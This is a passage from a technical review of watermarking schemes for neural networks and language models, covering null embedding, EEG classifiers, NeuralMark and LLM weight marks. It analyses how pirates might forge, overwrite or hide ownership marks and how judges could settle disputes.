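The pattern's strength depends on whether it is applied before or after normalisation. According to Altınay's poster about the same project, *Improving Classification Accuracy in Piracy-Resistant DNN Watermarking*, the pixels have these values before normalisation. If normalising means dividing by 255, as it usually does, the model receives 2000/255, or about 7.8. This is still outside the normal range, but 255 times weaker than in the original design. In 2019, Li and colleagues reported that values above 1,000 had the properties they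 wanted in all their models.

In the earlier example of a unit with weights of −0.1 and 0.1, the inverted pattern produced a total of 400. With pixels of ±7.8, it produces about 1.6. Later layers could handle a signal that small with little change, so the model has less to learn from the null embedding and loses less accuracy in learning it.

The published losses support the poster's account. On CIFAR-10, unmarked models had an average loss of 73.61 on images with the pattern. A program that limits probabilities to at least 10⁻⁷ can't produce a loss above 16.1, so this one must have calculated the loss from the raw scores. If the MNIST program worked the same way, a badly wrong answer there would also produce a very high loss. But the average MNIST loss was only 0.17, with 4.85% of the answers wrong. Even if the correct answers contributed nothing, the wrong ones averaged no more than 0.17/0.0485,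 or about 3.5, far below the loss of 200 that a single pixel of 2000 produced in the two-class example.

This evidence is indirect, and a digit model that almost completely ignored the pattern could also have a low loss. Altınay published the code, so anyone can check the order of the steps and repeat the experiment with pixels set to 2000 after scaling.

If the value was about 8, that could explain several of the differences from the original results. A weaker pattern would disturb unmarked digit models less and so cause more false positives. It would also lower normal accuracy by less, whatever its shape. The circle's half-point advantage might then shrink, grow or disappear at full strength.

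### Piracy resistance that nobody tested

In the 2024 bachelor's thesis behind the paper, Altınay and colleagues say that they did not repeat Li and colleagues' robustness tests. They see no reason to suspect that the shape affects piracy resistance, but recommend checking whether it does. The 2025 paper presents the modified watermark as robust against piracy and leaves out this caution. Its plans for future work include transfer learning and fine-tuning, but not piracy.

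Li and colleagues attribute piracy resistance to the way the owner's pattern constrains how the whole model classifies ordinary images. A pattern in a place the model hardly uses may reduce accuracy less because it constrains the model less. The shapes that look best in the Delft comparison could therefore give Alice the least protection against piracy.

A lower extreme value could also help Bob. In the two-class example, the effect of one training step grows with the square of the pixel value, so at 7.8 it is about 65,000 times smaller than at 2000. Bob's first few updates would be much less likely to wreck the model. The gradual attack also starts with low pixel values, but here the owner's procedure would set the low value and the judge would accept it.

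Dropping the true embedding creates a more direct problem, because the remaining training doesn't require the model to tell Alice's bits from anyone else's. With the peripheral pattern, every owner's key covers the same 36 pixels, and the keys differ only in which pixels are positive and negative. If the model learns to ignore those pixels, it passes the null check for all 2³⁶ patterns, or about 69 billion. Bob could then sign any string with his own key and immediately have a valid claim, which the true check in the original design prevents.

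Even if only Alice's exact bits passed, the fixed position and the missing label would make her key easier to match. Suppose Bob learned her peripheral pattern and could produce 1,000 signatures a second. He would need about two years on one processor core, or eight days on a hundred, to find a signature that gives the same pattern. With the original digit design, one core would need more than 10,000 years.

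Altınay and colleagues could check whether other people's keys pass by testing their marked models with 1,000 random signatures, which requires no training. If many passed, Bob wouldn't need a piracy attack. If almost none did, the next step would be to repeat Li and colleagues' 500 attacks for each shape, with the same extreme value throughout, and report how many succeeded.

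## Brain-signal classifiers: a 2025 test outside images

*Protecting Intellectual Property of EEG-based Neural Networks with Watermarking* (Fathi, Abdelaziz and Fares, 2025) tests piracy, which the Delft group did not attempt, on networks that read EEG, electrical recordings of brain activity from sensors on the scalp. The team, from the Egypt-Japan University of Science and Technology, put wonder filters into the networks and then trained a pirate watermark into them. The networks learned most of the pirate watermark and kept a normal accuracy of 74–82%. In Li and colleagues' experiments, such attacks cut average accuracy to 11–36%.

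Few people have tried to mark EEG models. *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2026) lists three works on watermarking or fingerprinting them, including this one. It places all three at the lowest of four protection levels, because a mark helps trace a stolen model but doesn't stop anyone from copying it or extracting information about the people whose recordings trained it.

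### From pixels to electrodes and moments

An EEG recording can be arranged like an image, with a row for each electrode and a column for each moment. A block of "pixels" then covers a few electrodes for a fraction of a second. The three networks in the study take differently shaped inputs:

| Network | Input size | What one value stands for |
|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 32×128 | one electrode at one moment within a second |
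| TSception | 28×512 | one electrode at one moment within four seconds |
| CCNN | 4×9×9 | one frequency band at one cell of an electrode grid |

As with images, hashes of Alice's signature determine the block's position, its bits and the fixed label. For CCNN, she first makes a 4×32 filter with one row per frequency band and one column per electrode. She then moves each column to its electrode's cell in the grid, which can break up a compact block.

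This small filter allows few keys. Fathi and colleagues don't give the block's size, but their formula produces n² bits for a square block, and a square block in a filter four rows high can be at most 4×4. A 4×4 block has 29 possible positions, 65,536 bit patterns and two labels, for a total of 3.8 million combinations. If each check took 0.78 seconds, as on Li and colleagues' activity model, Bob could find a signature that gives Alice's exact pattern and label in about a month on one machine, without any training.

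### What the owner's mark cost

The recordings come from DEAP, a dataset in which 32 people each watched 40 one-minute music videos and rated how pleasant each one made them feel on a scale from 1 to 9. The networks predict whether the rating was above 5, so guessing is right about 50% of the time. Fathi and colleagues cut the recordings into 76,800 one-second windows.

They trained each network without a mark and also with a mark, which they added in two ways, "from scratch" and "pretrain". They don't define "pretrain", but the name suggests that they added the mark to an already trained model, as Adi and colleagues did in one of their comparisons.

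| Network | How the owner added the mark | Normal accuracy, unmarked → marked | Null score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCNN | from scratch | 93% → 90% | 90% | 100% |
| CCNN | pretrain | 93% → 92% | 86% | 100% |
| EEGNet | from scratch | 97% → 91% | 91% | 100% |
| EEGNet | pretrain | 97% → 88% | 87% | 100% |
| TSception | from scratch | 87% → 85% | 84% | 100% |
| TSception | pretrain | 87% → 83% | 83% | 100% |

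According to the abstract, watermarking lowers accuracy by 5% or less. This holds for CCNN and TSception, but EEGNet lost six points with one method and nine with the other. The abstract also reports a null score above 99.4%, which none of these models reached. All six watermarks would still pass Li and colleagues' 80% threshold. The unmarked models scored 50–52% on the null check and 42–58% on the true check, so they would fail both.

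EEGNet may have lost the most because extreme values spread further through it. Its first filters are 64 samples long and slide along an input of 128, so a single extreme value can reach half of the first layer's outputs for that electrode. TSception's longest filters are the same length, but its input is four times as long, so an extreme value can reach only about a seventh of their outputs. EEGNet also has little spare room for a watermark, since the version trained on DEAP in *TSception* (Ding, Robinson and colleagues, 2021) had only 2,162 weights.

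### Why the accuracies are so high

Ding and colleagues used the same recordings to predict the same ratings and got much lower accuracies, 59.1% for TSception and 54.6% for EEGNet. They tested each model only on videos not in its training data.

They attribute higher scores elsewhere to the similarity between neighbouring pieces of a recording. If researchers shuffle the pieces before dividing them into training and test data, a model can get the answer right by recognising the recording instead of the emotion, because every piece from one video has the same rating. With one-second pieces and a random tenth of them held back for testing, about 99% of the test pieces would have an immediate neighbour in the training data.

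Fathi and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, which holds back a tenth of the data at a time, but don't say whether they kept each video's windows together. Accuracies of 87–97% suggest they did not. Kukhilava, Tsmindashvili and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, reviewed 216 papers and found that the field has no common procedure for such tests, including for splitting the data.

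This affects the watermark as well as the emotion prediction. Suppose the judge tests Alice's model on new recordings and its normal accuracy is 59%. Under Li and colleagues' definition, the null score can't exceed 59%, so Alice would fail at a threshold of 80% even if the model completely ignored her pattern.

The verification rule Fathi and colleagues state would avoid this problem, because it measures how often the model gives the same answer with and without the pattern, whether or not the answer is right. But they set the threshold at the model's normal accuracy, which has little to do with how consistent its answers should be. They also seem to have scored the answers in their tables against the correct labels, since they say the null scores are close to normal accuracy because the labels are the same.

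### Damaging the owner's mark

Fathi and colleagues fine-tuned the marked models in four ways, training either the last layer or all layers, and either keeping the last layer's weights or resetting them first. Training all layers did the most damage. In the harshest version, marks added from scratch scored about ten points higher on average than the others, which agrees with Adi and colleagues' finding for abstract pictures.

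TSception was the exception. Fine-tuning lowered the from-scratch model's watermark score to about 60%, while normal accuracy fell by only five points. The paper's discussion section attributes this weakness to the pretrain model instead. Transfer learning also lowered the from-scratch model's null and true scores to about 60%. In either case, Alice would fail the judge's test and Bob would still have a usable model.

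Pruning was less useful to an attacker. When Fathi and colleagues removed the smallest weights first, normal accuracy fell faster than the watermark scores. They report that the watermark stayed above 90% even after aggressive pruning, but in most of the models this can apply only to the true embedding, because most null scores were already below 90% before pruning. Randomly removing just 5% of EEGNet's units sharply reduced both normal accuracy and the null score.

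### The pirate watermark takes hold

For the piracy test, Bob makes a wonder filter with his own key and trains it into Alice's model. Fathi and colleagues say he has limited resources but don't state how much data he gets. They mention attacks of more than 100 epochs. Prog-Jacob posted public code under the paper's title. It includes an example attack on TSception with 30 epochs and a learning rate of 0.0005, half the rate used for Alice's training. The published results may have used other settings.

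| Network | Owner's method | Normal accuracy, before → after | Pirate's null score | Pirate's true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCNN | from scratch | 90% → 80% | 66% → 74% | 57% → 100% |
| CCNN | pretrain | 92% → 82% | 65% → 77% | 61% → 100% |
| EEGNet | from scratch | 91% → 74% | 50% → 75% | 9% → 99% |
| EEGNet | pretrain | 88% → 76% | 52% → 75% | 16% → 99% |
| TSception | from scratch | 85% → 80% | 50% → 79% | 69% → 99% |
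| TSception | pretrain | 83% → 80% | 52% → 79% | 57% → 99% |

At a threshold of 80%, all six pirate watermarks fail, but the TSception ones fail by only one point. A watermark with a true null score of 79% would still pass about one time in five when the judge uses 1,000 test samples. The judge can't raise the threshold much, because Alice's own watermark in the pretrain TSception scored only 83%.

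Bob's null scores are low mainly because the models have become less accurate. On EEGNet and TSception, his null scores are within a point of normal accuracy, so his pattern causes hardly any extra mistakes. If the judge set the threshold in proportion to normal accuracy, his marks in these two networks would do about as well as Alice's.

Fathi and colleagues' description of the outcome contradicts their own table. They write that training the second mark "completely fails" even after more than 100 epochs and leaves normal accuracy and the owner's mark unaffected, which resembles the 2019 results on images. They also repeat the 2019 argument that an undefined log(0) prevents the weights from changing, but Bob's training did change them, since his true score on the from-scratch EEGNet rose from 9% to 99%.

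The table also omits Alice's watermark scores after the attack. Fathi and colleagues say that her mark is still in the model, and they suggest settling the dispute by asking for a copy that contains only one mark, which is similar to Yao and colleagues' rule. But Bob might also have such a copy if he first fine-tunes TSception until Alice's mark drops to 60% and then adds his own. Fathi and colleagues did not test the two attacks together.

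### Whether the lost accuracy would deter a pirate

The abstract presents an accuracy loss of more than 10% in EEGNet and CCNN as evidence of piracy resistance. In the table, CCNN loses ten points and EEGNet loses 12 or 17, so the number of mistakes roughly doubles in three of these four models and nearly triples in the from-scratch EEGNet. That would probably make the model unsellable for a medical device. A company selling mood-based music recommendations might accept the extra mistakes, especially if its customers have no better model to compare it with.

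The owner's losses weaken the argument further. An owner who accepts a nine-point loss to watermark EEGNet can't easily claim that a ten-point loss makes CCNN worthless. But the pirate's loss comes on top of the owner's, so the from-scratch EEGNet ends up 23 points below the unmarked version.

TSception lost only five points in one case and three in the other. Fathi and colleagues concede that these drops are too small to show that the defence worked. The pirated TSception is 80% accurate, which is about the same as the pirated CCNN and only seven points below a TSception that never had a watermark.

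Because guessing gives about 50% here, a ten-point loss means more than it would on a task with ten classes. One way to allow for this is to measure how much of the model's advantage over guessing the attack destroys. By this measure too, the EEG attacks did far less damage. For the from-scratch models, they destroyed 25% of the advantage on CCNN, 41% on EEGNet and 14% on TSception, compared with 87% on Li and colleagues' digit models.

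All these losses may also overstate the harm to a buyer. If much of the models' accuracy comes from recognising recordings, Bob's training may mostly have damaged an ability that is useless on new patients. Repeating the attack with whole videos held back for testing would show how much useful accuracy he loses.

### Adding a first mark to a finished model

The EEG study may include a comparison missing from Li and colleagues' work, in which null embedding is added to a finished model that has no watermark. If "pretrain" means what it seems to, Fathi and colleagues tried this on all three networks. The table compares the resulting loss of normal accuracy, in percentage points, with the loss from adding a second mark.

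| Network | First mark, added to an unmarked model | Second mark, added to a marked model |
|---|---|---|
| CCNN | 1 | 10 |
| EEGNet | 9 | 12–17 |
| TSception | 4 | 3–5 |

The first column shows that null embedding worked on all three finished models, with null scores of 83–87%. This contradicts the claim, which Fathi and colleagues repeat, that it works only during a model's initial training. Both owners and pirates could therefore add a null embedding to an existing unmarked EEG model.

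The comparison with the second column suggests that Alice's mark gives some protection on CCNN, perhaps a little on EEGNet and none on TSception. However, the owner probably had more data than the pirate, and that alone could explain the larger losses in the second column. The list of training settings also calls the epochs for the from-scratch models "additional", so it is not entirely clear which models were already trained when the mark was embedded. A fair test would give both sides the same data and number of epochs.

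An older EEG watermark gives another reason to doubt that null embedding causes the resistance. In 2023, Xu, Zhong and Xiao marked the same three kinds of network with 100 abstract images. According to Fathi and colleagues, only EEGNet accepted a second mark made with another set of images, and pruning removed it but left the first. CCNN and TSception therefore resisted a second mark even though the first had no null embedding.

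### Attacks that could close the gap

Fathi and colleagues report no piracy tests with different learning rates, or with pattern values that start low and rise gradually. On digits, very low learning rates kept most of the accuracy but left Li and colleagues' pirate watermark at 13–19%. The EEG networks already learn the pirate watermark at the settings used, so a pirate who trained them more gently would only need to preserve a little more of their accuracy.

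Bob could also fine-tune on ordinary and marked recordings after embedding his mark, or try several keys and keep the best result. Fathi and colleagues report one average for each model, without the spread between runs or the number of pirate keys they tried. Because the averages on TSception were 79%, some individual attacks may already have passed the 80% threshold.

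## NeuralMark: a hashed key that chooses which weights carry the mark

Yao and colleagues propose NeuralMark in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*. It puts the owner's mark in the model's weights, and the model's normal accuracy doesn't depend on the key. A hash of the key determines which weights carry the mark, so two people's keys mostly lead to different weights. In the published attacks, the pirate's mark verified every time, and the owner's usually did too. NeuralMark therefore doesn't prevent a pirate from adding a second mark, and when both marks verify, a judge has to compare older copies of the model.

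### Two messages in the same weights

NeuralMark builds on the 2017 scheme of Uchida and colleagues, which reads each bit from the sign of Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ, where w holds one layer's averaged weights and X is the secret matrix. To embed the message, the owner adds its cross-entropy to the ordinary loss, with a weight of 0.01:

E_R(w) = −Σⱼ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)], with yⱼ = σ(Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ)

Here bⱼ is the j-th bit, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. If a bit should be 1 and its sum is 2, its term in the loss is 0.13. If the sum is −2, the term is 2.13. Training therefore pushes each sum away from zero, in the positive direction if the bit should be 1 and in the negative direction if it should be 0.

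Bob can minimise the same loss with a matrix and message of his own. Every bit depends on every number in w, so his changes also shift Alice's sums, and some of them cross zero. Uchida and colleagues tried this by writing another 256 bits into each of three layers:

| Numbers in w | Original bits that flipped | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 576 | 30.9% | 29% |
| 1,152 | 8.6% | 9% |
| 2,304 | 0.4% | 0.8% |

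The last column is a rough calculation, not a result from the paper. It assumes that both messages have 256 bits, ignores the image task, and has Bob make the smallest change that gives his sums the same margin as Alice's. Let f be the number of bits divided by the number of values in w. After Bob's change, Alice's sums average 1 − f times their old margin, with a standard deviation of √(f/(1 − f) + f²) times that margin. These figures are 0.56 and 1.00 in the smallest layer, so many sums end up below zero, and 0.89 and 0.37 in the largest, so almost none do.

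In a large layer, then, both messages remain readable and Bob's piracy attack succeeds. In a small layer, he also damages Alice's message, and he can damage it more by giving his own message a larger weight in the loss.

### From a key to a set of weights

Yao and colleagues respond by giving each party a different part of the layer. Alice embeds her mark as follows:

1. She draws a random matrix K with k rows and 256 columns. She hashes it with SHAKE-256, a hash function that can produce an output of any length, and gets a string of 256 bits, b = H(K).
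2. She chooses a layer and writes its weights in one long list.
3. She repeats b along the list and keeps only the weights that line up with a 1. She does the same with the shorter list that remains, for four rounds in total.
4. She averages the remaining weights in groups, which gives k numbers, w̃. This step is called average pooling.
5. She trains the model on L = L_m + λ·L_e(σ(w̃K), b). L_m is the ordinary loss, L_e is the cross-entropy between the bits in the weights and b, and λ is 1.

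The judge repeats the first four steps on the disputed model, reads the bits from w̃K and compares them with b. Alice's claim passes if b is the hash of K and at least 88.29% of the bits match (227 of 256). The chance that an unrelated key passes is below 2⁻¹²⁸. (The 2025 preprint set the limit at 88.28%, which would admit 226 matches and raise the chance to about 2⁻¹²⁶, still negligible.) The judge needs the model's weights for this test, as with the 2017 scheme.

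The mark has little effect on accuracy or training time. On CIFAR-10, a marked ResNet-18 reached 94.50% accuracy, compared with 94.76% for an unmarked one. Across nine other network designs on CIFAR-100, the largest drop in accuracy was 1.26 percentage points. Training took about 7% longer per epoch.

### An example with 16 weights

Yao and colleagues illustrate the filter with a layer of 16 weights and two four-bit strings, Alice's 1010 and Bob's 0110. The table shows which weights each of them keeps.

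| Stage | Alice (1010) | Bob (0110) | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 to 16 | 1 to 16 | 16 |
| After round 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 | 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11, 14, 15 | 4 |
| After round 2 | 1, 5, 9, 13 | 3, 6, 11, 14 | 0 |

With some invented values, the example also shows how the judge reads the mark. Suppose Alice's four weights are 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.4. Averaging them in pairs gives 0.2 and −0.3. Her key has four columns, and each column turns these two averages into one bit:

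| Column of the key | Sum | Bit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | −0.2 − 0.3 = −0.5 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 | 0 |

The bits match Alice's string. The third sum is close to zero, so further training on her loss would mostly raise that one. If Bob writes his mark into weights 3, 6, 11 and 14, none of her sums changes.

In a real layer, some of the weights Alice and Bob select will overlap. Two unrelated strings both have a 1 in about a quarter of positions, so after one round Bob has kept about half of the weights that Alice kept. In the next round, each string lines up with a different, shorter list, and the overlap halves again. After R rounds, about 1/2ᴿ of Alice's weights are also on Bob's list, which is 6% after four rounds. Yao and colleagues measured the overlap for five counterfeit marks and also found that it falls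 towards zero.

More rounds also leave Alice with fewer weights to average, about 1/16 of the layer after four rounds and 1/256 after eight. Averaging matters because small, unrelated changes to individual weights partly cancel out. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned a marked model at a learning rate of 0.01, 96.87% of the bits survived with averaging and 81.64% without it, which would have been too few to pass verification.

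### Why the hash has to select the weights

Hiding the choice of weights was not a new idea. Yao and colleagues credit a 2020 scheme by Feng and Zhang, which selects weights with a secret key, with resisting overwriting but not counterfeit keys. They show how Bob could counterfeit a key if the list of weights were a separate secret:

1. He takes as his K the identity matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and hashes it to get 256 bits.
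2. For each 1 he looks for a positive weight in Alice's model, and for each 0 a negative one.
3. He presents those 256 positions as his secret list. Multiplying by the identity matrix changes nothing, so the signs of the weights spell out his hash.

NeuralMark derives the positions and the bits from the same hash, so an attacker can't choose the positions. If he changes K to get better positions, the bits he has to match also change.

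The forging experiment used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Against the 2017 scheme, fitting a key to the fixed weights succeeded completely on both datasets. Yao and colleagues didn't try this attack on NeuralMark because they consider it infeasible to optimise a key through a hash. They only checked ten random marks, which matched 48.56% and 49.41% of the bits, about what guessing would give. NeuralMark's resistance to forging therefore depends on the hash function, and the experiment adds little evidence for it. The hash is still a much firmer basis than null embedding has on the activity task, where Bob needs only about 240,000 attempts.

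### Attacks with a stronger second mark

Yao and colleagues test overwriting on a marked ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. Bob adapts it to CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and trains his own mark into the same layer. This is fairly long, half the 200 epochs of the original training. He can strengthen the attack by raising the learning rate or λ, the weight of his message in the loss.

The table gives the results after the attack. The normal accuracy figures are for the NeuralMark model. Bob's mark scored 100% in every row for both schemes.

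| Bob's λ | Learning rate | Normal accuracy | Alice's mark, NeuralMark | Alice's mark, 2017 scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 93.65% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 93.53% | 100% | 94.53% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 93.09% | 100% | 53.90% |
| 1 | 0.005 | 91.76% | 99.60% | 73.04% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 91.58% | 92.18% | 62.10% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 75.2% | 50.78% | 47.26% |
| 1 | 1 | 10.00% | 44.53% | 53.51% |

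The separation protects Alice's mark even when Bob's λ is 1,000 times hers. All her bits survive because the larger λ acts on the weights in Bob's list, and few of those are hers. The 2017 mark drops almost to chance under the same attack. The choice of weights matters a great deal. Liu, Weng and Zhu's 2021 scheme writes the mark into the layer's most important weights without a secret key, and even the weakest attack in the table cut that mark to 48.82%.

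A higher learning rate is more dangerous because ordinary training then moves Alice's weights too. At a rate of 0.01, she lost 20 of her 256 bits when Bob added his mark. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the model at the same rate without adding a second mark, she lost eight. So Bob's mark caused some of the damage, but a good part came from fine-tuning.

At that point Alice has 236 correct bits, nine more than she needs. The next rate they tried is ten times higher and lowers Bob's accuracy by 16 points. They conclude that an attack strong enough to remove her mark ruins the model. But Bob could choose 0.02 or 0.03, which might remove the nine spare bits with a much smaller loss of accuracy. He could also combine a rate of 0.01 with a λ of 1,000. The published tests cover neither option, and either could remove Alice's mark and leave only Bob's.

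The margin also depends on the number of filtering rounds. At a learning rate of 0.01, Alice kept 243 bits with six rounds and 230 with eight, which is only three above the limit. Yao and colleagues suggest that too many rounds leave too few weights to average. They report one figure for each setting, without the spread between runs, so the seven-bit gap between four and six rounds could be due to chance.

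Alice did slightly better when Bob adapted a model trained on CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. At a rate of 0.01, she kept 96.48% of her bits, and the model's normal accuracy was 69.14%, compared with 71.78% at the lowest rate.

### When both marks verify

Bob's mark works in all of these tests, and adding it at a low learning rate does not reduce accuracy. His pirated model classifies 93.65% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.21% for an unmarked model that Yao and colleagues adapted in the same way. NeuralMark is therefore not piracy-resistant if the term means that nobody can add a second working mark.

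Yao and colleagues still count these attacks as failures, because Alice's mark survives and their rule about copies with a single mark then favours her:

| Copy | Alice's key | Bob's key |
|---|---|---|
| The disputed model | passes | passes |
| Alice's version from before the theft | passes | fails |
| A usable copy that Bob made from hers | passes | passes |

The last row shows NeuralMark's contribution. Under the 2017 scheme, Bob could raise λ until Alice's mark disappeared, leaving a working copy with only his mark. In the published tests of NeuralMark, no setting that kept the model accurate let him do this.

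He could still copy Alice's model by training a new network on its answers, put only his mark in the copy, and tell the judge that the copy is his original and the disputed model a later version. Yao and colleagues expect the cost of training a new model to deter him, but small image classifiers can be cheap to copy.

The judge can expose this story by comparing the weights directly. Bob made the disputed model by adjusting Alice's, so most of its weights should still be close to those in her archived version. They should not be close to the weights of a network that he trained from a random start. A dated record of both copies would also help. Without her archived version, Alice and Bob each have only a mark that passes verification.

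### Reordering the filters

Bob may be able to hide Alice's mark without any training, by reordering the filters in a layer. Uchida and colleagues point out that this order is arbitrary. If someone swaps two filters and makes the matching swap in the next layer, the model's outputs stay the same. Their scheme therefore averages over the filters before reading the message.

NeuralMark selects weights by their position in the list. If Bob shuffles the filters, different weights line up with the 1s in Alice's string, and the judge will probably misread about half of her bits. Bob can then add his own mark to the shuffled model, and only his will verify. Yao and colleagues consider forging, overwriting, fine-tuning and pruning attacks, but not this one.

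Alice should be able to undo the shuffle if she has kept a copy of the original model. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, a paper from Lenovo, solves the same problem for the rows of a language model's word table. Before reading the mark, it matches each row of the suspect model to the most similar row of the original and restores the original order. The same step should work for filters as long as Bob's training hasn't changed them too much, but NeuralMark's published verification procedure doesn't include it.

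### What is known about language models

Yao and colleagues put their mark into two small language models from 2019, GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, while adapting the finished models to turn structured data into sentences. All the bits were readable, and the quality of the text hardly changed. On BLEU, which measures overlap with reference texts, the small model went from 69.36 to 69.59 and the medium one from 68.7 to 67.73. Neither an owner nor a pirate has to train a model from scratch to add a mark this way. They tested overwriting on ResNet-18, not on GPT-2.

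*Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) calls overwriting a potent attack that most current techniques are vulnerable to. The clearest measurement of overwriting on a language model is in *EmMark* (Zhang and Koushanfar, 2024), which marks compressed models, where each weight is stored as a small whole number. The owner adds 1 to some weights and subtracts 1 from others, choosing them with a secret seed and a score that depends on how active each part of the uncompressed model is. To read the mark, she subtracts the original weights.

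They attacked OPT-2.7B, a model with 2.7 billion weights, by repeating the procedure with a different seed and different settings. When Bob changed 300 weights in every layer, more than 95% of Alice's mark survived, but the model's accuracy on language tasks fell from about 61% to below 20%. This is good evidence that removing the mark would badly damage the model.

It is much weaker evidence against piracy, because Bob doesn't need to change 300 weights per layer. Alice's mark uses 40, and Zhang and Koushanfar found that a layer can hold 100 without losing quality, so two marks of 40 should fit. Their attacks began at 100 changed weights, so they didn't test a mark as small as Alice's, which would suit a pirate better. They accept that Bob can show his mark in the altered model, but they rely on him not having the uncompressed model, which he would need to justify his choice of weights.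 The judge therefore has to ask for that model and check that the chosen weights follow from it.

Later work on language models has concentrated on attempts to remove the mark. Dai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, attach each bit to a fact already stored in the model, such as that Paris is the capital of France. They shift the model's internal representation of "Paris" towards a secret direction without changing the answer. When the verifier had the weights, an average of 0.95% of the bits were wrong after compression, merging with other models, distillation (training a copy on the model's outputs) and two kinds of fine-tuning. They also tested an attacker who knows which layers hold the mark and fine-tunes only those. None of these attacks adds a second mark, although writing 64 bits takes only about five minutes. Bob could choose 64 other facts, and the two marks might well coexist.

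Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models*, tested five models with 7 to 8 billion weights against a similar list of attacks, again without adding a second mark. Their design could be more exposed to overwriting than NeuralMark because it puts the mark in a small set of internal directions that matter to the model's predictions and change little under compression. Bob can search his copy for such directions and would probably find nearly the same ones. The two marks would then compete for the same space, as in the smallest layer of the 2017 tests.

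The robustness tests in *From Bits to Beliefs* likewise cover fine-tuning, pruning, compression, merging and altered questions. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) describes how to give each licensee a differently marked copy of a language model made of many specialised parts. It assumes that attackers may try to forge marks as well as remove them, and that only the owner holds the unmarked base weights. In a piracy dispute, only she could produce those weights, unless Bob had found a way to strip the mark from his copy.
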